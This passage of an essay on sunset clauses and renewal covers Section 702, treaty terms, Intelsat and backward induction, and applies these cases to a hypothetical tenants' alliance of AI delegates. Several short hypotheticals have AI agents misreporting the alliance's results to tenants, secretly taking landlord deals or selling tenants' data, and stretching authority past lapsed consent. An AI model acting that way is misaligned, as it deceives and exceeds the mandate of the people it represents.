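Hamilton added that an army large enough to threaten liberty could only grow by stages, which would take a conspiracy that lasted for years. Suppose that supporters of an oversized army have a 60% chance of controlling Congress at any given vote. They would need to win only once to pass a permanent law. With two-year appropriations, they must win five times to keep the army for ten years, and if the votes are independent, their chance of doing so is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. The real chance is probably higher, because most members keep their seats from one Congress to the next, so the votes are not independent. A useful army with the same support would be just as unlikely to last ten years.

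Gersen finds Hamilton's view plausible but far from obviously right. It isn't clear why a later Congress would fail to repeal a measure that is plainly against the public interest. Temporary laws may also be easier to pass, and legislators may examine them less closely when they come up for renewal. If so, a series of temporary laws could keep a bad policy going longer than a single permanent one would.

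Congress has kept funding the army, and nobody now treats the vote as a decision about whether to have one. The limit is also narrower than it looks, since the Justice Department concluded in 1904 that it covers only raising and supporting troops in the strict sense and doesn't stop the government from signing longer contracts for guns and equipment. The clause has therefore failed to end standing armies. It may still have helped the balance of power, because no president can keep an army for more than two years without going back to Congress. That benefit is hard to measure, since an army that behaves well because it needs the next appropriation looks the same as one that would have behaved well anyway. If an alliance of delegates won every renewal, its tenants would face the same problem.

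### Asking voters whether to start again

Fourteen American states must ask their voters every ten to twenty years whether to call a constitutional convention, an arrangement something like the periodic revision that Jefferson later proposed. The voters nearly always say no. Voters last called a convention through one of these scheduled votes in Rhode Island in 1984. Michigan, whose constitution dates from 1963, puts the question on the ballot every 16 years. Voters there turned it down in 1978, 1994 and 2010, and again on 3 November 2026, according to Michigan Public's *Proposal 1 for constitutional convention fails in Michigan* (2026). Arney (2026), in *Constitutional convention fails, Money Out of Politics approved*, describes the result as a loud "no".

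This record doesn't necessarily show that each generation examined its constitution and approved it. WKAR's *Michigan voters reject constitutional convention, approve campaign finance restrictions* (2026) reports that on the day Michigan voters rejected a convention, they overwhelmingly approved Proposal 2, which limits political contributions from utilities and government contractors. These voters were willing to change the rules of politics when they could see the change in advance. A convention reopens the whole constitution at once, so a voter who dislikes several parts may still refuse to risk the rest. Tenants who had to choose each year between keeping all of an alliance's rules and rewriting all of them would probably keep them too, and their votes would be weak evidence of support for any particular rule.

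In two states, proposals for a constitutional convention failed because the rules in effect counted blank answers as votes against. In Hawaii in 1996, about 164,000 people voted for a convention and about 160,000 voted against, but some 45,000 left the question blank. The state's supreme court held that the blank ballots counted towards the total, so the yes votes fell short of a majority. In Maryland in 2010, some 54% of those who answered voted yes, but the state requires a majority of everyone who votes in the election, including people who skip the question.

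A scheduled vote also depends on someone calling it. Oklahoma's constitution requires a vote at least every twenty years, but its legislature has not put the question to voters since 1970. An alliance that relies on its own operator to send out the yearly renewal form could fail in the same way, unless its authority ends if the date is missed.

### Do expiry dates make for better laws?

Gersen's modern case for temporary laws builds on Hamilton's. Temporary and permanent laws formally differ only in what happens if nobody acts. But passing legislation takes so much effort that Gersen thinks this difference matters a great deal, for two main reasons.

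The first concerns information. Lawmakers who respond to a new danger know least about it when they first legislate. An end date guarantees that they reconsider the law after some experience with it, and makes it easier to try out a policy. Gersen's main example is the law that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. Parts of the USA PATRIOT Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers, came up for renewal in late 2005. Congress extended them for three months, debated them intensely, and renewed most of them in March 2006.

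Gersen also argues that end dates strengthen the legislature against the executive, which has to ask for the law again, and give a later majority some of the control that an earlier one would otherwise keep. For example, Congress banned certain assault weapons for ten years in 1994, and in 2004 a later majority let the ban lapse despite proposals to make it permanent.

However, legislators can choose an expiry date that suits themselves. The Sedition Act of 1798, which made it a crime to publish malicious criticism of the government, expired on 3 March 1801, the day before the next president took office. The law could therefore protect the administration that passed it, but the opponents who won the election could not use it against that administration's members.

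Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, disputes most of Gersen's case. She argues that Congress writes and enforces its own rules of procedure, so it can get around them whenever political pressure is strong enough. She therefore doubts that an end date will make legislators deliberate. They often cannot tell in advance which policies will need a second look, or when, and interest-group pressure often keeps them from using that information when they have it.

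Her central example is tax law, where Congress has often used end dates to make a policy look cheaper. Suppose a tax cut costs $100 billion a year and Congress's budget estimates cover ten years. A permanent cut would appear in the estimates as $1,000 billion. A cut that ends after five years would appear as $500 billion, which makes it easier to pass under rules that require Congress to offset lost revenue. The other $500 billion should appear when the cut comes up for renewal, but whether it does depends on the baseline, the forecast against which estimators measure a new law. If Congress chooses a baseline that assumes the cut will continue, renewing it appears to cost nothing, and the other $500 billion never appears in the estimates. In 2025 Senate Republicans used such a baseline for the 2017 tax cuts, whose extension would otherwise have appeared to cost about $3.8 trillion over ten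 years.

End dates spread quickly through the tax code once legislators found this use for them. Congress's tax staff listed 18 expiring provisions for 1990 and 15 for 1991 and 1992 together. In 2010 they listed 251 that would expire between 2009 and 2020, including 69 in 2010 alone.

The same trick would work on tenants. This year's rent already reflects the alliance's effect, so a renewal notice that compares next year's rent with it hides what the alliance costs or saves. A fair notice would have to estimate what each tenant would pay without the alliance.

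Kysar also argues that temporary laws do three kinds of harm. First, when a tax break might end every other year, its beneficiaries have a reason to keep lobbying, and legislators have a reason to keep them worried, because people will pay to save something they fear losing. Second, businesses and public bodies cannot plan when they don't know which laws will survive. Third, temporary laws entrench the preferences of the majority that passes them, which is nearly the opposite of what Gersen claims. This could happen, for example, if a low official cost lets today's majority pass a larger tax cut than it otherwise could, and voters later see letting the cut expire as a tax increase. The 2001 tax cuts fit this pattern. They were due to end in 2010, but Congress extended them that December and made most of them permanent in January 2013.

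Experience in the American states partly supports Kysar's doubts. Colorado passed a law in 1976 that set dates for state agencies to close unless the legislature renewed them, and by the early 1980s about three dozen states had similar laws. Legislatures renewed nearly all the sizable agencies, and some states repealed or suspended their laws after concluding that the reviews weren't worth the effort. This record is hard to interpret, though, because an agency may have improved in order to survive its review.

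Gersen and Kysar disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Gersen wants a presumption in favour of end dates for newly recognised risks. Kysar wants a general presumption against end dates, but one that is weaker for emergencies and experiments and stronger where the reason for the end date is the budget. They disagree least about cases like an alliance of AI agents, which is new and experimental and isn't subject to a budget rule that would make it look cheaper if it were short-lived.

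Whether Kysar's worry about lobbying applies here depends on who renews. Legislators renew a law on behalf of other people, which makes them worth lobbying. If each tenant renews only for herself, no one's vote affects enough people to be worth buying. If a committee of tenants, or the delegates themselves, renewed for all 1,000, landlords and the alliance's operator would need to win over only a few decision-makers every December.

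### Eighteen years of Section 702

The most instructive recent case is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, an American surveillance power that Congress renewed repeatedly and then, in June 2026, failed to renew. It let the government collect the messages of foreigners abroad, with help from American communications companies and without a separate court order for each target. The collection also includes messages that Americans exchange with those foreigners, and agencies can search for them. Critics want the agencies to get a warrant before doing so. As that dispute went on, the periods between renewals grew longer and then became very short.

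| Decision | What Congress did | Expiry date it set |
|---|---|---|
| July 2008 | Created the power | 31 December 2012 |
| December 2012 | Renewed it | 31 December 2017 |
| January 2018 | Renewed it after a short stopgap | 31 December 2023 |
| December 2023 | Extended it through the annual defence act | 19 April 2024 |
| April 2024 | Renewed it with changes | April 2026 |
| April 2026 | Passed two stopgaps, of 10 and 45 days | 12 June 2026 |
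| June 2026 | Rejected another stopgap | None |

The 2024 renewal is fairly good evidence for Hamilton's view that an approaching deadline exposes a policy's faults. It followed revelations of abuses that included hundreds of thousands of improper searches, and its supporters point to 56 changes meant to address the criticism, CyberScoop reports. But an end date brings in new information only if somebody has gathered it by then. Two years later, Congress was considering whether to extend the law without knowing whether the changes had worked. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, a legal institute that campaigns for a warrant requirement, said "I don't think we know" what good they had done.

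In April 2026 the Trump administration asked Congress to extend the power for 180 days without changes, and Congress extended it for ten. On 29 April the House sent the Senate a bill to renew it for three years. The bill stalled in the Senate, and both chambers agreed to extend the power for another 45 days instead. The House passed this second short extension by 261 votes to 111, according to The Seattle Medium.

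Six weeks later the majority had gone. President Trump had chosen Bill Pulte, a housing regulator with little relevant experience, as acting director of national intelligence, and Democrats refused to renew the surveillance power while he held the post. CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026) reports that a procedural vote failed in the Senate on 5 June, when seven Republicans joined the Democrats. On 11 June the House rejected a short extension by 218 votes to 198. The Associated Press' *Spy law on track to lapse after Congress fails to act* (2026) reports that 19 Republicans and nearly all Democrats voted against it. Trump then nominated Jay Clayton as permanent director, but that did not break the deadlock. The power expired on 12 June, for the first time since Congress created it.

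So an expiry date can end even a power that leaders of both parties have called essential. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, had warned that about 65% of the president's daily security briefing depended on Section 702. If Section 702 had been permanent, it would almost certainly still be in force, because its opponents would have needed to pass a repeal bill, which the president could have vetoed.

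The vote is much weaker evidence that Congress thought the power itself was wrong. The 218 opponents included Republicans who wanted a warrant requirement and Democrats who said they could support renewal under a different director. The Democrats' objection was still relevant to the power because it concerned who would use it. Similarly, a tenant who trusted her delegate in January might refuse to renew in December if the company behind it had replaced the model. Five days after the lapse, Trump set a condition unrelated to the power, saying he would not approve a renewal unless Congress also passed the SAVE America Act, a bill on voting. Anyone whose approval is required for a renewal can ask for something in return, so the more approvals an alliance needs, the more often it may lapse for reasons unrelated to its performance.

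### How the surveillance outlived the law

Very little changed when Section 702 lapsed on 13 June. The special court that oversees this surveillance approves the government's procedures for up to a year at a time, rather than individual targets, and the government then directs companies to cooperate. The court had given its latest approval on 17 March 2026, and the law let any order, authorisation or directive already in effect continue until its own expiry date. Collection could therefore go on until March 2027, about nine months after the lapse, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains.

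When the court gave that approval, Section 702 had about a month left to run. A power that expires on date T, under which officials can grant permissions that last for a period L, may in practice continue until

T + L

if they grant the last permission on the final day. With a limit of one year, surveillance under a law that expired in June 2026 could have continued until June 2027. The real end date depended on when the government last went to court, and the public could not read the court's order, which was still classified when the Congressional Research Service wrote in late June.

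Some people doubted that this arrangement would hold, because companies might refuse to hand over messages under an expired law. Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) describes the theory that the programme can continue as untested in court. But there is a close precedent. The law that preceded Section 702 expired in February 2008, and Yahoo refused to obey a directive issued under it. The surveillance court ruled that the directive remained valid, and a higher court upheld the decision, although it did not discuss whether the lower court still had jurisdiction. The Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026) adds that Congress later strengthened the rule, that companies which comply remain protected from lawsuits, and that those which refuse face fines of at least $250,000 a day. The Brennan Center had a reason to stress this, because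 it wanted members of Congress to feel able to vote no, but the Congressional Research Service, which serves both parties, reads the rule the same way.

Fear of losing surveillance had helped earlier renewals pass. Supporters of the power had again warned that surveillance would "go dark" on 12 June, which put pressure on members to accept a bill without reforms. Once members knew that collection would continue, they could hold out for the terms they wanted, but they also had no urgent reason to act. In July Roll Call found Congress busy with other things, and one Republican, Derrick Van Orden, described the programme as "sort of dark, it's not really dark". Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, told Michigan Public (2026) that the lapse was clearly not a "horrific risk", though he thought it irresponsible to accept any risk that Congress could so easily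 avoid.

An earlier lapse shows how much the wording of such a rule matters. In March 2020 Congress let Section 215 of the PATRIOT Act expire. The section had allowed the government to demand business records in intelligence investigations, and the government could keep using that power for any investigation begun before the expiry date. The rule set no deadline for ending those investigations, so part of the power may outlive the law indefinitely.

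The danger for the tenants is general permissions. Suppose their alliance's authority ends on 31 December, but it can appoint negotiators for up to six months at a time. If it appoints one on 30 December, that negotiator could still commit tenants to new leases in late June, long after they had declined to renew the alliance's authority. Ibrahim and Li's rule that delegated authority may only narrow would prevent this if it covered time as well as scope.

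A lease signed in June could still stand, because the alliance fixed its terms while it had the tenant's consent. The court's approval of March 2026 is more like a general mandate, since the government can presumably keep choosing new targets under it until it expires. If the alliance ended general mandates but honoured signed leases, its members could vote no without causing an emergency, as members of Congress could in June, but the power itself would not carry on as it did then.

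When a power lapses, its holders may also look for another source of authority. On 6 June, six days before Section 702 expired, two senior Republican senators, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, urged the administration to identify what intelligence it might lose and other ways to collect it, and if necessary to draft an executive order authorising surveillance to fill the gap. Without such an executive order or a new law, once the March approval runs out the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, and will have to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. An alliance that loses its tenants' consent might similarly look for a clause in each delegate's original instructions that seems to permit the same bargaining.

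### Which Congress gets to decide?

By 20 November 2026 Congress had not renewed Section 702. The midterm elections that month gave Democrats control of both chambers from January, and supporters of the power concluded they should act before then. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, described a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence authorisation act, which Congress almost always passes. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, also wanted the outgoing Congress to settle the matter, because he expected "a very different 702" to emerge from the next one. Opponents led by Senator Ron Wyden refused to accept a renewal without major reforms. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Wyden said he had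 never felt so close to achieving them.

Both tactics would weaken the benefits that Hamilton and Gersen expect from an end date. If the renewal is part of a defence bill, a member cannot vote against surveillance without voting against the rest of the bill, so the vote no longer shows what members think of surveillance. If the outgoing Congress decides, the later majority loses the control that the end date was supposed to give it. Congress had already used a defence act to extend Section 702 in December 2023. Rulers have abused renewals far more seriously, as with Germany's Enabling Act of 1933, but the supporters of Section 702 would need only the ordinary rules of procedure to use either tactic.

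An alliance could use both tactics on its tenants. It might put the renewal on the same form as a rent discount, so that tenants who refuse the renewal lose the discount. Or it might ask for renewal in October, just before 300 new tenants move in, and start the new term in January. Both tactics would be harder to use if the rules required a separate question on renewal and set the date of the vote and who may take part in advance.

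## What do treaties with a fixed term show?

A treaty is closer to an alliance of delegates than a law is, because each party to a treaty consents to join, while legislators who renew a law decide for everyone who lives under it. For *The Continent of International Law*, the political scientist Barbara Koremenos drew a random sample of agreements from the United Nations' treaty collection and found that the typical one has a limited term. Over 80% of the economic agreements set a termination date, compared with just over half of the environmental ones.

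Koremenos points out that this is hard to reconcile with a common view in her field, that a state makes its promises believable by limiting its own future choices. It also departs from the legal default under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which generally gives parties no right to withdraw from a treaty that has no clause on ending or leaving it.

### Learning who gains

*Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos 2001) explains limited terms with a formal model. The parties expect to gain from cooperating but don't know how the agreement will divide the gains. They learn this from experience, and a limited term lets them correct a division that has turned out badly. A limited term is less useful when there is more noise, meaning variation in results that has nothing to do with the agreement. Noise makes it harder to tell who is gaining from the agreement, so the parties have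 less information when they renegotiate. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005) adds that states should use limited terms more when they dislike risk and less when the cost is high.

A simplified calculation, which is not hers, shows how these forces combine. Suppose two parties expect to cooperate for L years and can renegotiate once, after T years. Renegotiation is worthwhile if

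a × s² × R × (L − T) > k

where

R = s² / (s² + n²/T)

Here s is the standard deviation of the parties' initial uncertainty about the true division of gains, and n is the standard deviation of the noise in a single year's results. The parties' risk aversion is a, the cost of renegotiating is k, and R is the share of the initial uncertainty they have resolved after T years. Waiting longer raises R but leaves fewer years to benefit from the better terms. The results below are for ten years of cooperation.

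| Noise in one year's results | Uncertainty resolved after one year | Best time to renegotiate | Harm avoided, in years' worth out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the initial uncertainty | 50% | after 2.3 years | 5.4 |
| Twice the initial uncertainty | 20% | after 3.5 years | 3.0 |
| Four times the initial uncertainty | 6% | after 4.4 years | 1.2 |

More noise makes renegotiation less valuable and the best date for it later. If k is high enough, renegotiation is never worthwhile. Parties who renegotiate repeatedly incur k each time, which is a reason to do it less often.

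A tenant's rent might rise by $80 because the alliance gave way on her building or because a large employer moved to the city, and she can seldom tell which from a single year's results. If the only purpose of a term were to learn whether the alliance divides its gains fairly, the tenants should probably wait several years before their first renewal. A yearly term needs some other justification, such as changes in the tenants' own lives.

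The model fits the evidence well. *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos, 2019) describes a sample of 234 agreements from 1925 to 2004. One set of coders judged how uncertain each agreement's consequences were, and a separate set recorded its terms, so that neither judgement could influence the other. An agreement counted as highly uncertain if shocks could substantially change who gained from it, or if nobody could be confident how it would work in practice. About 60% met that standard, and Koremenos reports strong support for the prediction that such agreements are more likely to have a limited term.

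That is good evidence about when states choose a limited term, but weaker evidence that the term makes their cooperation last, because no one assigned the terms at random. *Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* gives another reason for caution, arguing that the legal and institutional setting of the negotiations also affects how long states commit.

Koremenos's 2019 essay disputes the legal scholar Julian Nyarko's use of an agreement's survival as a measure of its reliability. She objects that many agreements end because the parties meant them to. Medical treatment hasn't failed when a patient stops going to hospital because a broken limb has healed. Between 1957 and 1967, the United States and Taiwan kept up their trade in surplus farm goods through four successive agreements, changing the goods and the amounts each time.

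She also argues that a permanent treaty may survive because it requires so little of its members. In her view, the temporary coffee agreements of the Cold War involved a much deeper commitment than the permanent convention against racial discrimination. If the same is true for delegates, tenants might safely give an alliance wider powers for one year than they would give it indefinitely.

### Coffee quotas

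The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 is her clearest case. Coffee prices had been swinging sharply, and the agreement was meant to raise and steady them by giving each exporting country a quota. Importing countries helped enforce the quotas. An exporter's quota also determined how many votes it had.

Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their dominant position, while many African states were rapidly expanding production and didn't want quotas based on the old market. Koremenos thinks a permanent agreement would have made this dispute impossible to settle. A limited term let each side accept quotas that it would not have accepted permanently. The members changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2% in 1962 to 30.8% under the 1983 agreement.

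The United States had its own reason to prefer a limited term. It disliked cartels but feared that falling coffee prices would ruin its Latin American neighbours and push them towards the Soviet Union. Koremenos thinks the United States would probably not have joined an agreement without an end date.

The end date was only one of the things that held the members together. The coffee agreements also spelled out punishments in great detail, as Koremenos (2014) notes elsewhere. After a quarter of a century of successful renegotiation, the members could not agree on new quotas, and the quotas collapsed in July 1989, four months before the Berlin Wall fell. Coffee prices dropped by roughly half within months, at great cost to growers. Koremenos's account implies a more orderly end, in which the cartel was no longer necessary once prices had stabilised, the Latin American economies had diversified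 and the United States had won the Cold War.

Tenants in different buildings could have the same disagreement. Those in a fashionable district might want the alliance to divide its bargaining effort according to current rents, while those in a district about to get a new railway station would want to revisit the division later. A limited term could let both groups join now, but it would work less well if the first group could block any later change, as a big coffee exporter could.

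### Three treaties reach their dates

Later treaties show how much depends on what the parties may do when the date arrives.

| Treaty | First term | Who must agree to continue | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | 25 years from 1970 | A majority of the parties | The parties made it permanent in 1995 |
| New START, on American and Russian nuclear weapons | 10 years from 2011 | Both parties, for one extension only | They extended it in 2021, and it expired in February 2026 |
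| United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), on trade | 16 years from 2020, with a review after six | All three parties | The United States declined to extend it in July 2026, but it remains in force |

The NPT allows only five of its members to have nuclear weapons. During the negotiations in the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union wanted a treaty of unlimited duration. Italy and West Germany, among others, did not want to give up such weapons permanently before seeing how the treaty worked. The compromise was a conference after 25 years, which could extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods, but could not simply let it end. Koremenos uses these negotiations as the main case study for her 2001 model.

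In May 1995 the conference extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote, as part of a package that included a promise to complete a ban on nuclear tests by 1996. That choice fits the model, because 25 years of experience had removed much of the uncertainty. But the states without nuclear weapons could no longer press the nuclear powers to disarm by making the next extension depend on it. The review conferences of 2005, 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed final document. If the members of an alliance could abolish its end date by majority vote, a single vote would remove the need for any later renewal.

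New START limited the long-range nuclear weapons that the United States and Russia could deploy. The two presidents agreed on its single five-year extension on 3 February 2021, when the original term was about to run out (Arms Control Association, *New START on the Brink*). On-site inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and never restarted (CFR, *Nukes Without Limits*). In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the limits informally for another year. Donald Trump called this a "good idea", but his government never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*).

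The American complaints fit Koremenos's model. China's arsenal was growing quickly, Russia had developed new weapons, and the treaty had never covered Russia's large stock of tactical ones. The end date gave the United States an occasion to ask for better terms, but it didn't produce an agreement. China refused to join disarmament talks at that stage. Russia said it would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did, so some restraint outlived the treaty, though neither side was legally bound to continue it. On 19 November 2026 the three countries announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement set out no steps towards limits on their arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

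New START allowed only one extension, so the two governments could not simply have extended it again in 2026. A cap on renewals is meant to force the parties to negotiate a new agreement, but it also removes the easiest way to keep an acceptable one in force while they look for a better one.

During the USMCA negotiations, the first Trump administration proposed that the agreement should end after five years. Canada, Mexico and much of American business objected that this would make investment too uncertain, as Brookings' *USMCA review reviewed* (2026) explains. The compromise was a 16-year term with a joint review after six years. If all three governments confirm in writing that they want to continue, they get another 16-year term. If any government declines, the agreement stays in force and they meet every year until they extend it or reach the end date.

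On 1 July 2026 Canada and Mexico agreed to extend the USMCA, their trade agreement with the United States, but the United States declined to renew it in its current form. An American official said that Trump would seek separate deals with each neighbour, lasting up to ten years (Fox Business, *US decides not to renew USMCA trade pact*, 2026). The USMCA will now expire on 1 July 2036 unless the three governments extend it, which they can do at any time (White & Case, *USMCA 2026 Joint Review*, 2026). In November the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, raised renewal with Trump at a meeting of just under twenty minutes (Percival, *Canada, Mexico Press Trump to Renew USMCA Trade Pact*, 2026). Early in December the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that the three countries might reach an interim deal at the coming G20 summit (EconoTimes, *Greer Says Interim U.S.-Canada-Mexico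 Trade Deal Could Be Reached at G20*, 2026).

Brookings calls the review a procedural success but thinks the governments misused it. They could have updated the rules on digital trade or critical minerals, but the public discussion was mostly about American tariffs, migration, fentanyl and border security. This seems hard to avoid when, as with Section 702, anyone whose approval is needed can ask for something in return.

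Still, because ten years separated the first review from the end date, a refusal to renew did not close a border or cancel a contract. Tenants could copy this by deciding in June whether to renew authority that ends in December, which would give anyone who declines six months to make other arrangements. But a tenant who has lost confidence in the alliance would remain under its authority for those six months, unless she could also leave early.

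### Why states end military alliances early

An alliance can be renewed every time and still fail when its members need it. Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy formed the Triple Alliance in 1882 for five years. At the first renewal, in 1887, Italy got better terms, including German support against France in North Africa. From 1891 the treaty ran for six years and extended automatically for six more unless a member objected a year in advance. The members renewed it by agreement in 1902 and December 1912.

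But in 1902 Italy also secretly promised France that it would stay neutral if France were attacked. When war broke out in August 1914, Italy declared itself neutral, arguing that the alliance covered only defensive wars. In May 1915 it declared war on Austria-Hungary. The renewals had shown only that Italy found it useful to remain a member, but its allies took them to mean more. Similarly, a tenant could renew with one alliance in December while her delegate negotiates with a rival alliance.

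The political scientists Brett Ashley Leeds and Burcu Savun studied such breaches in *Terminating Alliances* (2007), separating them from alliances that ended as planned. They found that states were more likely to break an alliance after something had changed its value to them, such as a shift in a member's power, a change in its political institutions or a new alliance with an outsider. Italy's understanding with France was close to a new alliance of this kind.

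Any of those changes can happen between renewal dates. A shorter term reduces the time a member must spend in an alliance it no longer values, but a fixed date will usually still come too early or too late. Leeds and Savun's findings therefore support requiring reconsent after important changes as well as on a fixed date, and suggest that a pact with another alliance should count as such a change. Applying these findings to tenants is an inference, though, and a tenant who can leave at any time has less need to break the agreement.

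### Intelsat's interim agreements

Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites, began under rules that its members had agreed to replace. In 1964 the United States was well ahead in satellite technology and wanted a quick deal. European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements that gave the United States about 60% of the votes and guaranteed that its share would never fall below 50.5%. The agreements also made an American company, COMSAT, the system's manager. In return, the United States committed to negotiating definitive agreements later, which it expected to be less favourable to it (Forethought, *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, 2025).

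Even in the interim period, the United States could not make fourteen kinds of important decision without another 12.5% of the votes, which required some European support. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

Negotiations on the definitive agreements opened in February 1969. The first conference produced several competing proposals and set up a committee to reduce their number. Japan and Australia then offered a compromise, a working group turned it into a draft, and a final conference settled the text in May 1971. The new terms capped the American share of the vote at 40%, however much the country used the system. COMSAT lost its role as manager after a transition that ran until 1979, and members gained a procedure for setting up separate regional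 systems.

The definitive agreement opened for signature on 20 August 1971, exactly seven years after the interim one. According to the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), to take effect it needed approval from two thirds of the interim members, together holding two thirds of the investment shares, and it came into force on 12 February 1973. The interim rules stayed in force until then.

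Intelsat's members had a duty to renegotiate, but the old rules would have continued if they had failed, so this was not a sunset clause in the strict sense. If the rules had expired after five years, the satellites would have lost their legal basis just as the bargaining began. Keeping the old rules in force avoided that danger, but it gave the United States, which those rules favoured, a reason to negotiate slowly.

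### Temporary rules for the first AGI project

William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar propose Intelsat as a model for governing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Forethought's 2025 report defines as AI that can match the best human performers at almost any economically valuable mental work. Their *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (2026) considers what might happen if several governments built AGI together. AGI might quickly lead to far more capable systems, and the project that controlled them could become so powerful that it amounted to a world government.

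They argue that nobody knows how to design such a government well, and that people would do better after more thought and with the help of the advanced AI itself. They therefore think the founders should set up an explicitly interim structure and commit to renegotiating it after a set number of years, as Intelsat's members did. MacAskill has also proposed reauthorisation clauses for any major new institution of this kind, and thinks Intelsat's temporary rules helped persuade other countries to join. His fuller plan, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, is also meant to avoid locking in major decisions where possible.

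MacAskill and Hadshar hold these views weakly. They describe the 2026 note as work in progress and argue only that the prospect of a world government makes interim rules more attractive.

If the members couldn't agree in a crisis, the project would lose its authority under a reauthorisation clause but keep it under a duty to renegotiate, as at Intelsat. With a duty to renegotiate, whoever benefits from the interim rules could therefore delay an agreement without losing those benefits.

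A more serious difficulty is that the project in MacAskill and Hadshar's scenario might need nobody's consent by the time its interim term ended. The United States gave up its majority at Intelsat partly because it still needed other countries. A global system required ground stations on their territory, and winning their goodwill was much of the point. The project in the scenario could automate nearly the whole economy and disarm every other military, so the governments that controlled it could refuse to renegotiate. An end date protects the weaker parties only if they still have some power when it arrives. MacAskill and Hadshar also recommend that several governments share control from the start so that no single one can take over.

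A tenants' alliance cannot disarm anyone, but if its members' own delegates had stopped working by the time of renewal, the members would also have less power then than when they joined.

### Who negotiates the renewal?

The cases so far mostly support limited terms under uncertainty, although a known end date may discourage cooperation as it approaches. They apply imperfectly to delegates, because states negotiate their own renewals. When Brazil bargained over coffee quotas, its officials had their own harvest figures. Before the USMCA review, American law required the trade representative to consult widely and to send Congress a report at least 180 days ahead, assessing how the agreement was working and stating a position on renewal. Canada and Mexico had their own trade ministries, so they did not have to rely on that report.

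A tenant may have nothing comparable. Her delegate knows the rents, remembers the bargains and drafts the summary she reads in December. If she asks it whether to renew the alliance, she is asking an agent that takes part in it. The parties in Koremenos's model learn from experience, but this tenant learns mainly from what the alliance's agents tell her. They could make its results look better than they were, or blame a bad result on noise.

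States have a milder version of this problem, since diplomats and international officials may want to keep the institutions that employ them. The closest parallel is COMSAT, which ran Intelsat's satellites and stood to lose that job in the definitive agreements. It lost the job because dozens of governments negotiated the new terms through their own delegations. A tenant would be in a similar position to those governments if she could get advice from someone outside the alliance who had access to its records.

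MacAskill and Hadshar's proposal has the same weakness on a much larger scale. They expect AGI to help governments write better permanent rules, but governments would then be taking advice from the systems those rules are supposed to govern.

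## Does a known end date undermine cooperation?

A fixed term can persuade parties to join an agreement and still give them a reason to cheat before it ends. Suppose two delegates in the tenants' alliance agree to refuse private offers from the landlord, so that both tenants can hold out for lower rents. Either delegate could secretly accept a discount, but the other would stop cooperating once it found out. If the alliance ends for good on 31 December, the threat of losing that cooperation no longer deters either delegate by December.

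### How cooperation unravels

Game theorists study this temptation through the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The table shows how much one delegate gains for its tenant in a month.

| | The other delegate refuses private offers | The other delegate takes one |
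|---|---|---|
| It refuses private offers | 3 | 0 |
| It takes one | 5 | 1 |

If the delegates meet only once, both take the private offer and each get 1. If they meet every month with no known end date, a delegate that takes the offer gets 5 now but can expect 1 a month afterwards instead of 3, so refusing can leave it better off.

If both delegates know that December is the last month, the threat of later punishment no longer sustains cooperation. Neither can be punished after December, so both take private offers that month. Both can foresee this in November. Since they will defect in December whatever happens, defecting in November brings no further punishment, so they defect then too. The same reasoning, which game theorists call backward induction, applies to October and every earlier month back to January.

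Some philosophers question one step of the backward-induction argument: whether, after ten months of cooperation, a delegate must still expect the other to defect in December. *Backward-Induction Arguments* (Sobel, 1993) defends the argument by specifying what the players must know about how they would act if the game had gone differently. It also stresses that little follows for ordinary, imperfect players.

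### How likely must renewal be?

The argument holds only if the delegates know which month is the last. If the tenants might renew the alliance in December, a delegate that cheats that month risks losing another year of cooperation.

Let p be the chance of renewal if both delegates have cooperated, and suppose that any defection, or a lapse, leaves each tenant with 1 a month for ever. The delegates discount the future by a factor δ of 0.95, so a gain next month is worth 95% of the same gain now. Cooperation adds 2 a month to the 1 that a tenant would get anyway. At the start of a 12-month term, the total value of that extra 2 a month is

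W = 2 × (1 − δ¹²) / (1 − δ) + δ¹² × p × W

The first part covers the twelve months of the term, and the second covers the chance that another term follows. Since δ¹² is about 0.54, this gives

W = 18.4 / (1 − 0.54p)

In the last month, a lone defector gains 5 − 3 = 2 at once and gives up the chance of a new term starting a month later. Cooperation can survive if

δ × p × W ≥ 2

which works out as

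p ≥ 2 / (17.5 + 1.08) ≈ 0.11

Cooperation is easier to sustain in earlier months, because a delegate that defects in June also loses the extra 2 in every month left in the term. If cooperation holds in December, it therefore holds all year. With no chance of renewal, the left side of the condition is zero, and cooperation unravels from December backward.

Now suppose a defector could sell the landlord a list of the most that every other tenant would pay, and that this brings 23 instead of 5. The immediate gain is 20, and the condition becomes

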